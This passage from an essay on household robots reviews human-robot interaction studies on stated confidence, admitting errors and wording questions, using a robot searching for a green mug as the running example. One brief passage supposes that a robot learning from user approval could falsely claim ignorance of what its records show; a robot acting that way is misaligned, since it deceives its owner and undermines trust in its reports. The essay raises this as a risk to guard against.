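Students accepted 75 per cent of the doubtful robot's explanations and 63 per cent of the confident robot's. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The main test gave a probability of 0.04 that chance alone would produce such a result, but it was one-tailed, so it counted only differences in one direction. The researchers found that direction surprising, and a test that counted both directions would have given about 0.08. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between students and between problems, also gave 0.04.

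In a second experiment with 45 students, half of the robot's answers were deductions, for example that James did not exercise regularly. Students accepted 87 per cent of the deductions. The robot's manner had no detectable effect on their response to these, but it again affected their response to the explanations. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that doubt is a sign of hard thinking, and that listeners value this when an answer requires weighing several possibilities.

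A simpler reading is that "I don't know for sure" fits the evidence, while "that's easy" claims too much, since nobody could know from two sentences that James had a heart defect. On either reading, the result applies to guesses. A robot might gain from sounding unsure when it says the green mug is probably in the cupboard, but doubt would add nothing to its report that it has never seen inside. Because the problems had no correct explanation, the experiment cannot show whether the students were right to agree more often.

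### Stating confidence before the person decides

A listener can't tell good answers from bad ones by a furrowed brow that never changes. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, tested statements of doubt that varied with the evidence. Their simulated robot used a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a model for planning when the robot cannot fully observe the state of the world. The robot kept a probability for each possible state, updated these probabilities after every sensor reading, and chose the action with the highest expected reward. Sentence templates turned parts of this model into explanations.

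The researchers analysed data from 202 people who worked with the robot online on three missions, searching eight buildings in each. The robot scanned each building with a chemical sensor and a camera, plus a microphone in one version, and declared the building safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation and had to start the search again. The robot was always right for some participants, but for others it had a faulty camera and sometimes missed armed men.

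With the faulty robot, the results depended heavily on what it added to its verdict:

| What the robot added | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Correct decisions (%) | Successful missions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 71.9 | 52.2 |
| Chemical and camera readings | 4.28 | 74.0 | 43.0 |
| Chemical, camera and microphone readings | 6.07 | 87.0 | 93.7 |
| Its confidence, as a percentage | 6.15 | 91.9 | 97.0 |

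The percentage helped because the robot's confidence fell when its other sensors contradicted the camera, so low figures tended to go with wrong verdicts. The microphone helped in a similar way, since a person who learned of a suspicious conversation could put on the gear even if the camera had found nothing. With only two readings, participants might work out that the camera was unreliable but still couldn't tell whether a particular building was safe.

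Participants made more correct decisions when the robot stated its confidence because they were better at choosing when to overrule it. They did not follow its advice significantly more often. With the robot that was always right, none of the additions had a significant effect on trust or performance, so the experiment found no sign that stating confidence harms either when a robot is reliable.

The size of the improvement is uncertain for two reasons. Wang and colleagues ran the study in two rounds, and both of the additions that worked came in the second, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed. They also excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If those people left because the explanations confused them, excluding them would make the explanations look better than they were.

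Admitting a fault can also raise trust in a robot more than it deserves. People who heard the robot with the broken camera state its confidence gave it a trust rating of 6.15, close to the average of 6.46 for the robot that never made a mistake. They may have been rating the robot together with its warnings, which did make it nearly as useful. But they also reported a better understanding of how it made decisions, although a confidence percentage doesn't explain that and could not have shown them that the camera needed repair. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which explanations that worked like excuses led people to trust an unreliable system more.

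### Accurate and random self-assessments

A robot can also report its chances of success before it starts a task. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could let the robot drive itself, steer it by hand or abandon the task. Hitting a crater ended the task, debris threw the robot off course, and most of the map was dark until the robot explored it.

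The robot assessed itself by running 100 simulations of the task and comparing the outcomes that met a minimum score with those that fell short. It converted the result into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", and the participant saw a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." Some participants saw labels based on the simulations, while others saw labels the software picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks with no report.

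Such a report is useful because the participant can still change course. Each task began with five bonus points. Failure removed all five, and giving up removed three. If a participant left all the driving to the robot and the chance of failure was p, continuing would leave 5(1 − p) points on average, and giving up would leave two. Giving up was therefore better when p was above 0.6, so participants needed some idea of p to know whether to give up.

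With accurate reports, people failed significantly fewer tasks and gave up more often than with no reports. The statistical test treated 904 attempts as independent although each person made several, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of that test, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the reports being accurate.

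They measured reliance by comparing the number of moves made by the robot and by the person:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot made 30 moves and the person 10, the result would be (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5, and if the person made every move it would be −1. People took over more when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence. But they tended to follow the report even when it was inaccurate, so a robot that wrongly reported low confidence could make someone take over unnecessarily.

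The reports changed what people did with the robot much more than how they rated their trust in it. Trust ratings were slightly, but not significantly, higher with accurate reports than with none. How well the robot drove had a large effect, with ratings about one standard deviation higher for the good driver than for one that chose half of its moves at random.

### When the stated doubt is wrong

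Conlon's participants had trouble telling good reports from bad ones, and an experiment with software instead of a robot suggests that this is common. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to recognise cities from photographs, with three options for each. A person chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence differed between groups:

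| Average stated confidence (%) | Suggestions adopted (%) | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | People who noticed the mismatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (too low) | 40.5 | 6.5 | 28.6 |
| 70 (accurate) | 57.0 | 11.9 | – |
| 80 (too high) | 69.6 | 7.2 | 26.2 |

Too much confidence from the AI led people to accept wrong suggestions, and too little led them to reject correct ones. Both mistakes reduced the benefit of the AI's help by about the same amount. A robot that hedges everything therefore becomes less useful to its owner, who stops using answers that are good enough. The three groups behaved differently but did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI.

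In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and whether each answer was right. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more correct ones, and overall they did not benefit significantly more from its help than the first group had.

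This second experiment is some of the best evidence for the first view of admissions. Average trust in the overconfident AI's predictions fell from 5.22 in the first experiment to 4.42, although the predictions were just as accurate. The feedback on its errors probably does not explain the fall, because people with the well-calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback and their trust did not drop significantly. People seem to have heard that the AI's confidence was too high and concluded that its answers were bad too.

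The admission in that case was about the AI as a whole, and knowing that its confidence runs about ten points too high does not help anyone decide which suggestion to reject. A robot avoids this problem when it names a specific cupboard it has not seen.

### Claims that people did not believe

A robot can also lose trust by talking about what it knows. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) ran an online experiment in which 151 people moved a table out of a room with a robot called HERB. HERB had to face the door for its sensors to detect it properly, but the starting position made the opposite direction look easier. When a participant pushed the wrong way, one version of HERB could only push back. A second could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise." A third could say "I think I know the best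 way of doing the task."

All the participants who worked with the commanding robot ended up turning the table its way. So did 79 per cent of those with the robot that claimed to know best and 60 per cent of those with the silent one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trust ratings for the commanding robot matched those for the silent robot to within half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers could not show such a match for the robot that claimed to know best, and concluded that it did not retain people's trust. However, failing to show that two average ratings are equal is weaker evidence of lost trust than showing that one is lower.

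The comments make their conclusion more plausible. One participant wrote that HERB "thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered if someone had programmed it to oppose him. Nikolaidis and colleagues suspected that the words "I think" had affected the ratings, so they tested "I know the best way of doing the task" with 52 more people. The ratings were similar, and several participants still did not believe the robot's claim.

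HERB was right and had a good reason, but never gave it. One participant who worked with the commanding version guessed the reason anyway, commenting that "it wanted to see the doorway". If HERB had said "I can't see the door when I face this way", it would have admitted a limitation and explained its behaviour in one sentence. Nobody tested that sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of admitting a limitation, though it is good evidence against asking people to take a robot's knowledge on faith.

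### Expressive robots and their mistakes

Khemlani's doubtful robot had a face that could frown. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) give designers a reason for caution about having a household robot express doubt in the same way. Their *Science Robotics* study, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction*, compared two versions of Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, one version gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and the other said exactly the same words without moving.

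Fifty men each had three conversations with one of the two robots. They chatted, picked an item that would help them survive on a desert island, and ranked five paintings, and the robot then tried to change their minds. The robot made sense in the first two conversations, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical reasons. The researchers surveyed the men after each conversation and counted how often they changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. They also measured activity at the front of the brain with forehead sensors and tested saliva for oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding.

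Trust ratings fell sharply for both robots, and the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half. The expressive robot's errors also came with more activity in brain regions people use to judge others' intentions. With that robot, higher oxytocin was associated with lower trust, and lower trust with less influence on decisions. These associations did not appear with the motionless robot, which suggests that people took its errors as technical faults and the expressive robot's errors as bad manners.

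Reports of the study can make the finding sound simpler than it is. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), an article for a general audience, states that errors damaged trust and reduced influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The chain from brain activity to behaviour came from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns that the researchers did not set out to test. All the participants were young men, and the errors were social ones, unlike fetching a white cup instead of a green one, which breaks no rule of conversation.

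The robot in this study never admitted anything, so the result is not direct evidence against admissions. Ayaz and colleagues want to test next whether acknowledging an error helps. The study does suggest that a frown or a sad face, unlike the plain sentence about the cupboard, can lead the owner to treat a missing entry as a character flaw. Chen and Yao's listeners, who remembered hesitant answers as refusals, seem to have made a similar inference about motives.

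### Admitting a mistake after it happens

If a robot admits ignorance before a person relies on it, she has a chance to avoid the error. An admission after the error can only explain what happened and affect how she treats the robot next time. The answer about the mug comes after the robot has brought the wrong cup but before the owner has concluded that the green mug is gone, so it can explain the first error and help her avoid the second.

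Most research on admissions after the fact is about repairing trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns with it to place plastic puzzle pieces on a printed outline. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot made a deliberate error. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding a piece.

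Each participant saw the robot react to these errors in three ways. In one, it carried on without comment. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. In the third, it named the problem and apologised, and it corrected the error itself if it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up.

After the misplaced piece and the failed grasp, both the vague admission and the full one led to significantly higher trust than silence. The two admissions did not differ significantly in trust, even though the full one came with a repair. After the freeze, neither admission had a significant effect, so the tests do not support the claim in the paper's discussion that admitting a freeze lowered trust.

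Silence also made one participant doubt their own reasoning, an effect that ratings of the robot would not capture. The participant reported that the misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". Similarly, if the robot confidently tells the owner of the green mug that there is no green mug, she may wonder whether she broke it.

Participants disagreed about the vague admission. Some liked being asked to help and felt more sympathetic towards the robot, while others thought it was making them do its job. Because both spoken reactions included an apology, the experiment can't separate the effects of admitting the error and apologizing for it. The researchers had also told participants beforehand that the robot could detect some of its mistakes, which may have made its silence seem worse.

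Apologies appear to repair some parts of trust better than others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks or counted how many were left. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44 per cent of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in their answers to questions about how the robot interacted and communicated. Their belief in its competence recovered only in part, which is roughly appropriate because an apology is no evidence that the robot will count better next time.

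*Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (Shill, Hakim and Dey, 2024) reports a much higher figure, with 84 per cent of people trusting a small humanoid robot more after it admitted its errors and apologised. The 94 participants asked the robot ten general knowledge questions, some of which it answered wrongly on purpose. But it apologised after every error, so the study had no comparison with a robot that left its errors unacknowledged, and people may have just liked talking to it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the admissions raised trust.

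The reason a robot gives for an error can also affect trust. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, an experiment published in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, participants followed a partner, either a robot or a virtual human, that was supposed to warn them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting that it had missed the threat repaired every aspect of trust the researchers measured. Explaining that it had chosen the faster route repaired participants' view of the partner's ability but not of its goodwill or integrity.

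This result implies that people should forgive "I didn't know the mug was there" more readily than "I knew, but the white cup was closer." If so, a system that learns from its users' approval could learn to claim ignorance when its records show that it knew. Checking each admission against the world model would prevent this, just as it prevents invented reasons.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because their robots differed in real accuracy. In the study by Wang and colleagues, stating confidence made a large difference to people with the faulty robot but no detectable difference to those with the perfect one, because a perfect robot has no errors to warn about. In the experiment by Conlon and colleagues, good driving raised trust far more than good reports did. An owner will not, and should not, trust a robot that keeps bringing the wrong cup just because it describes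 its gaps well.

The stakes may also matter. In the building search, someone who ignored a low confidence figure could lose the whole search, while the gear took only about 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Khemlani's students lost nothing by agreeing with a bad explanation, so they could respond to the robot's manner alone. No study here varied only the stakes. The puzzle experiment came closest, since admissions helped with the two errors people rated as severe but not with the freeze. But the freeze was also easy to mistake for a pause to think, so an apology may have done little there because people hadn't noticed a problem.

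The evidence is mixed on whether specific admissions work better than vague ones. Two sensor readings were specific but did not help. A vague "something might have gone wrong" did about as well as a full account when the puzzle piece was in plain view, since the person could see the problem herself. But Tabatabaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which detailed explanations of a failure restored trust better than generic ones.

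A better rule may be that an admission helps when the listener can check it or use it. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast their result with a driving study, in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" improved people's driving. A driver can see the obstacle, but someone holding one end of a table can't verify that a robot knows best. The sentence about the cupboard fits this rule because the owner can open the door. If she finds the mug, she learns that the robot was telling the truth about its ignorance.

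First impressions may have biased several of the experiments against the robot. Tabatabaei's participants began with a puzzle that went perfectly, after which their average trust was 6.66 out of 7, leaving little room for it to rise. Pepper behaved well for two conversations before its errors began. An owner who hears on the first day that the robot knows only what it has seen would start with lower expectations and might be less disappointed by the white cup. This is plausible and fits a finding cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues that trust falls most steeply after the first failure. But none of these experiments compared an early admission with a late one.

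Repeated errors do not always reduce trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues found no significant change in trust between the second failure and the third. After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds of failure rated the robot as less intelligent than did people who had seen the same kind twice, perhaps because one recurring fault looks easier to contain. They also cite a study in which trust in a robot rose over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same, as people learned what to expect. In another study they cite, however, a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure.

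A household robot would admit ignorance repeatedly over months, whereas even the long sessions with Pepper lasted about two and a half hours. The owner may appreciate the honesty the first time she hears about the unseen cupboard, but by the fourth time she will reasonably want to know why the robot still hasn't looked inside or asked her what is there.

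## Asking so that people can correct the robot

By the fourth time the owner hears about the unseen cupboard, she can fairly complain that she could have told the robot weeks ago what is in it. If the robot had added "but I may be wrong" to each answer to encourage her to correct it, she still would not have known which belief to correct or what the robot needed from her. She might naturally reply, "Of course we have a green mug," which is true but doesn't tell the robot where to look. She may also doubt that replying is worth the trouble, especially if she once told the robot about the dishwasher and it made the same mistake the next day.

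### What an invitation should contain

*Uncertainty Resolving Questions for Social Robots* (2023) argues that questions are meant to get particular information, so designers should judge them by the answers they get. The owner's difficulties with "I may be wrong" suggest how a robot could get better answers.

As in a full explanation, the robot should state the belief in question, here that it has no record of a green mug, and the evidence for it. It should also make clear what kind of answer it needs, in this case a place, and offer an easy way to give it, such as a word or a pointed finger. Finally, it should say what it will do with the answer, so that she can decide whether to bother. The whole invitation might be:

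"I have no record of a green mug. I've looked on the rack, the counter and the table, but never inside the cupboard left of the sink. Where is it? You can tell me or point, and I'll look there first next time."

Kruijff and Brenner (2009), in *Phrasing Questions*, name two requirements for a robot's question. Transparency means that the listener can tell what the question is about, and scaffolding means that she can tell what kind of answer the robot is looking for. Stating the robot's belief and evidence provides transparency, while asking for a place and offering to accept pointing provide scaffolding. The promise to look there next time meets neither requirement, but without it she has little reason to answer.

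The invitation takes about 17 seconds, nearly as long as the full explanation, and the robot can shorten it in the same way. If she has just asked about the green mug, the robot can start with the cupboard.

### Requests for someone who was not watching

A robot may need help from someone who has not been following its work, such as an owner reading in the next room. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, studied how a robot can word such a request. Their small wheeled robots assembled an IKEA table and had a problem about once every two minutes, for example when a table leg slipped out of a gripper. The software compared the table's expected and actual states before and after each action. When they differed, it looked up what a person could do to fix the problem, then searched for a sentence that would get the person to do it.

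A simple rule is to pick the sentence that best fits the desired action. This favours short sentences, because each added phrase is another chance of a poor fit, so the robot says "Give me the white leg" even when there are several. The researchers instead scored each sentence by the probability that a listener would choose the right action:

h(Λ) = s(Λ, a\*) / Σₐ s(Λ, a)

Here Λ is the sentence, a\* is the action the robot is requesting, and s(Λ, a) measures how well the sentence fits action a. The sum covers every action the listener might think the robot means. Suppose there are two white legs, and "Give me the white leg" fits each at 0.9 (these numbers are made up). Then h = 0.9/1.8 = 0.50. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might fit the right leg at 0.8 and the other at 0.1, which gives h = 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The longer sentence has the higher h even though it fits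 the requested action slightly less well.

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* reports an online test of this method with four scenes and five possible actions in each. People saw a picture of a scene and a request, then picked the video of the action that they thought the robot wanted:

| How the robot chose its words | Example | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Help me." | 21.0 |
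| Template | "Please hand me part 2." | 47.0 |
| Best fit to the action | "Give me the white leg." | 52.3 |
| Best chance of being understood | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64.3 |
| Written by the researchers | A longer request that names the leg and where to put it | 94.0 |

"Help me" was useless, because people who heard it did only about as well as guessing, which would have scored 20 per cent. Modelling the listener significantly improved the results, but the robot's best sentences were still far less clear than those the researchers had written and refined through trials. Many people confused a leg "near" the black table with one "under" it. A household robot asks some questions often, such as what is in a particular cupboard. Its designers could write those by hand, test them on people, and leave only the unusual ones to software.

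The researchers also ran a test with real robots and 16 people, who worked on a separate assembly task and helped only when a robot asked. Half heard "Please help me" and half heard specific requests. Specific requests raised the share of error-free help from 57.1 to 77.6 per cent. The share of requests that people satisfied within a minute rose from 70.3 to 80 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant, probably because people who heard a vague request had time to try several things. The robots were far from independent, since the experimenters had to step in 34 times to protect the hardware or stop a software loop.

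A motion-capture system gave these robots the precise position of every part, whereas the robot in the kitchen is asking because it doesn't know where something is. It can still use the method by describing what it doesn't know in terms of things that it has recorded and the owner can see. If there is a cupboard on each side of the sink and the robot asks "What is in the cupboard?", she has an even chance of thinking of the wrong one. Adding "left of the sink" tells her which one it means. An extension, *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans*, lets the robot refer to where an object used to be, which would suit an outdated entry, as in "Where is the mug that was on the desk on Monday?"

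### Explaining a failure so that someone can fix it

Tellex's robots knew what the person should do. Often a robot knows only what went wrong, and the person has to work out the remedy. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which explanations help untrained people do this. Participants watched a simulated Fetch robot try to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. When it failed, they had to identify the cause and a solution. Each participant received one of five kinds of explanation, which would sound roughly like this for the mug:

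| What the explanation contained | Version for the mug |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (The robot stops in silence.) |
| The failed action | "I could not find the mug." |
| The failed action and its context | "I could not find the mug because it is hidden from view." |
| The last successful action and the failed one | "I finished scanning the counter but could not find the mug." |
| All of these | "I finished scanning the counter but could not find the mug because it is hidden from view." |

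The fullest explanation best helped people identify both the cause and the solution. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier study, compared only explanations with and without context. Including context significantly improved people's choice of remedy, compared with naming the failed action or saying nothing.

If a robot says only "I could not find the mug," its camera could be broken, the mug could be missing or the robot could be in the wrong room. If it adds that the mug is hidden from view, a person can try moving whatever is in the way. If it also reports its last successful action, such as reaching the counter, nobody wastes time checking whether it got there.

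Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write such explanations from the robot's recorded state. In a second study, its explanations worked as well as the hand-written ones, even in an office absent from its training data. The researchers limited the work to problems that an untrained person could understand, such as an object out of reach.

Das and colleagues assume that the robot can identify the cause of its failure, but a robot that has never seen inside the cupboard doesn't know whether the mug is there or somewhere else, such as the dishwasher. It would be guessing if it said that it failed "because" the mug is in the cupboard. It can truthfully say, "I finished scanning the counter and could not find the mug, and I can't see inside the cupboard left of the sink." This still suggests opening the cupboard door. Nobody appears to have tested whether people act on this wording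 as readily as on an explanation that gives a cause.

### Context, stated doubt and the robot's guess

Stephanie Rosenthal, Manuela Veloso and Anind Dey studied what else a robot should include in a question. They considered a description of the surroundings, the robot's guess, how unsure it is, and feedback about the sensors behind the guess. In one experiment, people building with blocks answered a toy robot's questions about shapes. In the other, a mobile robot led people through a building and asked for help working out where it was. Hidden operators controlled both robots.

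In *Ask The Right Question* (Goodwin, 2012), people had limited time for their own tasks and could ignore the robot. They answered more carefully when it expressed uncertainty, but it also had to put its question in context to get a correct answer. They responded more readily when the robot was uncertain, yet didn't seem to notice that it was. A questionnaire about the wording could therefore miss its effect, so designers should check the answers people give the robot.

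Designers should also be wary of relying on expert opinion. In both experiments, the same combination of additions to the question produced the most accurate answers, beating the combination that specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best. *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (2010) discusses similar issues for software agents in general, and lists uncertainty, context, a predicted answer and a request for feedback as the most common features of their questions.

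Context helps only if the person can answer the question. Suppose the robot sends the owner a photograph of the shelf and asks which object is her mug. If the handle faces the wall and the picture is dark, she may be no better able to identify it than the robot's software. *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance* (2016) describes a robot that, before asking, predicts whether people could recognise what is in its images. In one example, the robot had trouble identifying two sites, but only one was likely to be hard for people. The robot drove to that one for a closer look and asked people about the other. The predicted success rate of the people it asked was 1, compared with 0.12 under a benchmark method.

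### Yes or no, a list, or an open question

The form of the question determines how much the owner can tell the robot in one reply. Earlier, the robot estimated a probability of 0.50 that the mug was in the cupboard and 0.20 that it was in the dishwasher. If the owner knows where the mug is, asking "Is it in the cupboard?" will locate it 50% of the time, and asking "Is it in the cupboard, in the dishwasher or somewhere else?" will locate it 70% of the time. Asking "Where is it?" could locate it every time, but the software might not understand a reply such as "in with the good plates".

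| Form | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | One strong candidate | She agrees without checking |
| List of options | A few likely places | She picks the nearest option when the right one is missing |
| Open question | No good candidate | The software misunderstands the answer |
| Pointing at an object | Several similar objects in view | It can't single out something the robot has never seen |

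When a robot asks a question with a list of options, the list should include "somewhere else" and "I'm not sure". People tend to prefer choosing from a list to being asked for confirmation, even when a yes/no question would be quicker.

Researchers at Brown University combined a yes/no question with pointing. Their robot, a Baxter, fetched objects that people asked for by speech and gesture. World Economic Forum's *This algorithm lets robots ask you a question if you've confused them* (2017) explains that the robot estimated how sure it was of what the person wanted. If it was sure enough, it handed the object over; otherwise, it held its gripper above its best guess and asked, "this one?" When several similar wrenches are on a table, pointing to one is easier than describing it. Pointing also avoids the confusion between "near" and "under" that affected Tellex's requests.

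The robot asked nothing in a third of the trials, always asked in another third, and asked only when it was unsure in the rest. IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Knows the Right Question to Ask When It's Confused* reports that asking only when unsure was both the fastest and the most accurate. The researchers had expected never asking to be fastest and always asking to be most accurate. Always asking did worse partly because every answer gave the speech software another chance to make a mistake, such as transcribing "yes" as "hand". Since even a one-word answer can be misheard, a robot should repeat what it heard before it changes its records.

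The questions also misled people about the robot. Brown CS (2017) reports that participants thought it could understand phrases like "on the left" and might be tracking their gaze. It could do neither, and its language model recognised only object names. Someone who believed it understood such phrases might answer "no, the one on the left" and assume she had corrected the robot. This is another reason to make clear which answers it can use.

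In the kitchen, the robot can point at the cupboard door while it asks what is inside. The owner could also tap the cupboard in a picture of the room, an option covered in the next section.

The robot can also ask about a general rule instead of a single object. Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz distinguished three types of question a robot can ask while learning a task. For the mug, a label question would be "Does it go here?", a demonstration question would be "Can you show me where it goes?", and a feature question would be "Do all the mugs go in this cupboard?" Georgia Tech reports that when people played the part of the learning robot, about 82 per cent of their questions were about features. When others taught a humanoid robot called Simon, 72 per cent called its feature questions the smartest, though this rating does not show that the answers were more accurate. A feature question can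 spare the owner many later questions, but a careless "yes" would do more damage because the robot would apply it to every mug in the house.

### When the question suggests the wrong answer

Suppose the robot holds its gripper over the mug with the hidden handle and says, "This is a bowl, isn't it?" The owner glances over from the stove, sees something round and green, and says yes. A person has now confirmed the wrong label, so the robot has less reason to doubt it.

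Suggestions in questions can also distort memory. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which Cindy Bethel's team showed 100 people a slide show of a theft. Some then answered questions that mentioned objects not in the scene. When a human asked these questions, recall accuracy fell by 40 per cent. A small NAO robot questioned other participants, which the article presents as a way to avoid this problem. People may therefore be less inclined to accept a false suggestion from a robot than from a person. But the participants had just watched the slides, whereas an owner who can't remember where she left a mug has little to check a suggestion against.

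Children may be more easily led. *Three and 4 year old childrens response tendencies to various interviewers* (2016) discusses evidence that three-year-olds say yes to yes/no questions on impulse, which matters if a child is the only person in the kitchen to answer the robot.

This made-up example shows how much harm people can do by agreeing with a robot's guess when they don't know the answer. The robot asks its owner 100 times whether an object is in a particular place, and its guess is right half the time. The owner knows the answer 60 times and answers correctly. The other 40 times, she doesn't know and agrees with 80 per cent of the guesses. She says yes 62 times in total: 30 from knowledge, 16 that happen to be right and 16 that are wrong. If the robot records every yes as a fact, about a quarter of those entries are false.

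Now suppose the robot adds "or aren't you sure?" and the owner agrees only 20 per cent of the time when she doesn't know. She says yes 38 times, and 4 of those answers are wrong, or about one in ten. The robot gets fewer answers, but it learns which places it still has to check.

This seems to conflict with including the robot's guess in a question, which Rosenthal and colleagues considered. A guess can help the person understand what the robot means, and it shortens her reply. Including it is fairly safe in the Brown experiment, because someone who wants a particular wrench already knows which one it is. With the mislabelled mug, the owner can easily answer "What is this?" without hearing the robot's guess, so the robot should leave out "bowl" and compare it with her answer afterwards. If she asks the reason for the question, the robot can tell her.

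### Inviting knowledge before anything goes wrong

So far the robot has asked because it was stuck or had made a mistake. It can also let people see what it doesn't know and volunteer what they know. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) describes an unusual example, a mobile robot that resembled a pavement delivery robot and had a peephole. Passers-by could look through it to find out what was wrong, instead of the robot calling out for help or displaying its uncertainty on a screen. A hidden operator controlled the robot while the researchers observed how people on the street reacted. The peephole was meant to make people curious and so avoid the pressure and disruption of a direct request.

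A robot's owner will be less curious about it than a passer-by, but the principle could still work at home. The robot could keep a short list of questions on a screen for her to answer whenever she likes. This would suit questions about what is in the cupboard, but not questions the robot needs answered before it puts something in the microwave.

She could also mark a map before the robot sets off. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025), in *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, start from the observation that people often know more about a place than the robot does, but have no way to tell it what they only half know. They built three ways to mark where an object might be on a floor plan:

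- With sliders, the user selects points and sets a probability for each.
- With painting, she colours the map, making likely areas brighter.
- With ranking, she selects points and puts them in order of likelihood.

Twenty-eight people from the US Naval Research Laboratory tested the three methods online. Their task was to help a robot put an umbrella in a colleague's bag when the robot didn't know where either object was. Participants used each method in turn, each time receiving three new possible places for each object and the probability of each place. The software compared their entries with the probabilities they had received, then simulated a robot that searched the most likely places first.

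| Measure | Sliders | Painting | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score (0–100) | 66.6 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| Time taken (seconds) | 151.5 | 140.7 | 108.8 |
| Errors in the order of places | 1.06 | 2.74 | 1.23 |
| Average length of the robot's plan | 32.3 | 31.3 | 40.3 |

Ranking was significantly faster and more usable than sliders, and people found it less mentally demanding. Painting led to significantly more errors in the order of places than either other method. The simulated robot took more steps on average with rankings, but no two methods differed significantly in the number of steps. Porfirio and colleagues suggest that painting did not hurt the search because a blurred patch sends the robot to the general area, which makes up for small mistakes.

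Participants worked from probabilities on the screen, so the experiment tested how well people can enter what they know, not how good their knowledge is. An owner has to estimate her own uncertainty, and she may be wrong even when she is sure that the mug is in the cupboard.

The three methods also differ in whether she can express doubt about all the places she marks. With sliders, she can give the cupboard 0.6 and the dishwasher 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 means "somewhere else". If her numbers add up to more than 1, the software scales them down, so 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.6 and 0.4. Some participants found this confusing. Painting doesn't allow for "somewhere else", because the software divides the brightness near each place by the total brightness of the map. If she paints only the cupboard, however faintly, it gets a probability of 1. A ranking can't express this doubt either, since she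 would put the cupboard first whether she was 95 or 40 per cent sure.

A floor plan is also not enough for a kitchen. The map in this study shows rooms and surfaces from above, so a wall cupboard, the counter below it and the drawer under that all appear in the same spot. The owner would have to choose the cupboard by name or tap it in a side view.

For a single mug, she will probably just speak, and a simple question can show how sure she is. If she says "It's in the cupboard," the robot could ask, "Did you see it there today, or is that where it usually goes?" Most people can answer this more easily than they can give a percentage, and the robot learns whether she saw the mug there or is relying on where it's usually kept.

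### Three invitations about the mug

The robot has brought the white cup and has a few seconds of the owner's attention. It could say one of three things:

- **A hedge:** "I may be wrong about the mug."
- **A yes/no question:** "Is the green mug in the cupboard left of the sink?"
- **A full invitation:** "I've never seen inside the cupboard left of the sink. Is the green mug in there, somewhere else, or aren't you sure? I'll check before I bring another cup."

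What the robot learns depends on where the mug is and what the owner knows:

| Situation | Hedge | Yes/no question | Full invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows it is in the cupboard | Perhaps that a green mug exists | Where it is | Where it is |
| She knows it is in the dishwasher | Perhaps that a green mug exists | One place where it is not | Where it is, if she names the place |
| She doesn't know | Nothing | Possibly a guess that sounds like a fact | That it should look for itself |
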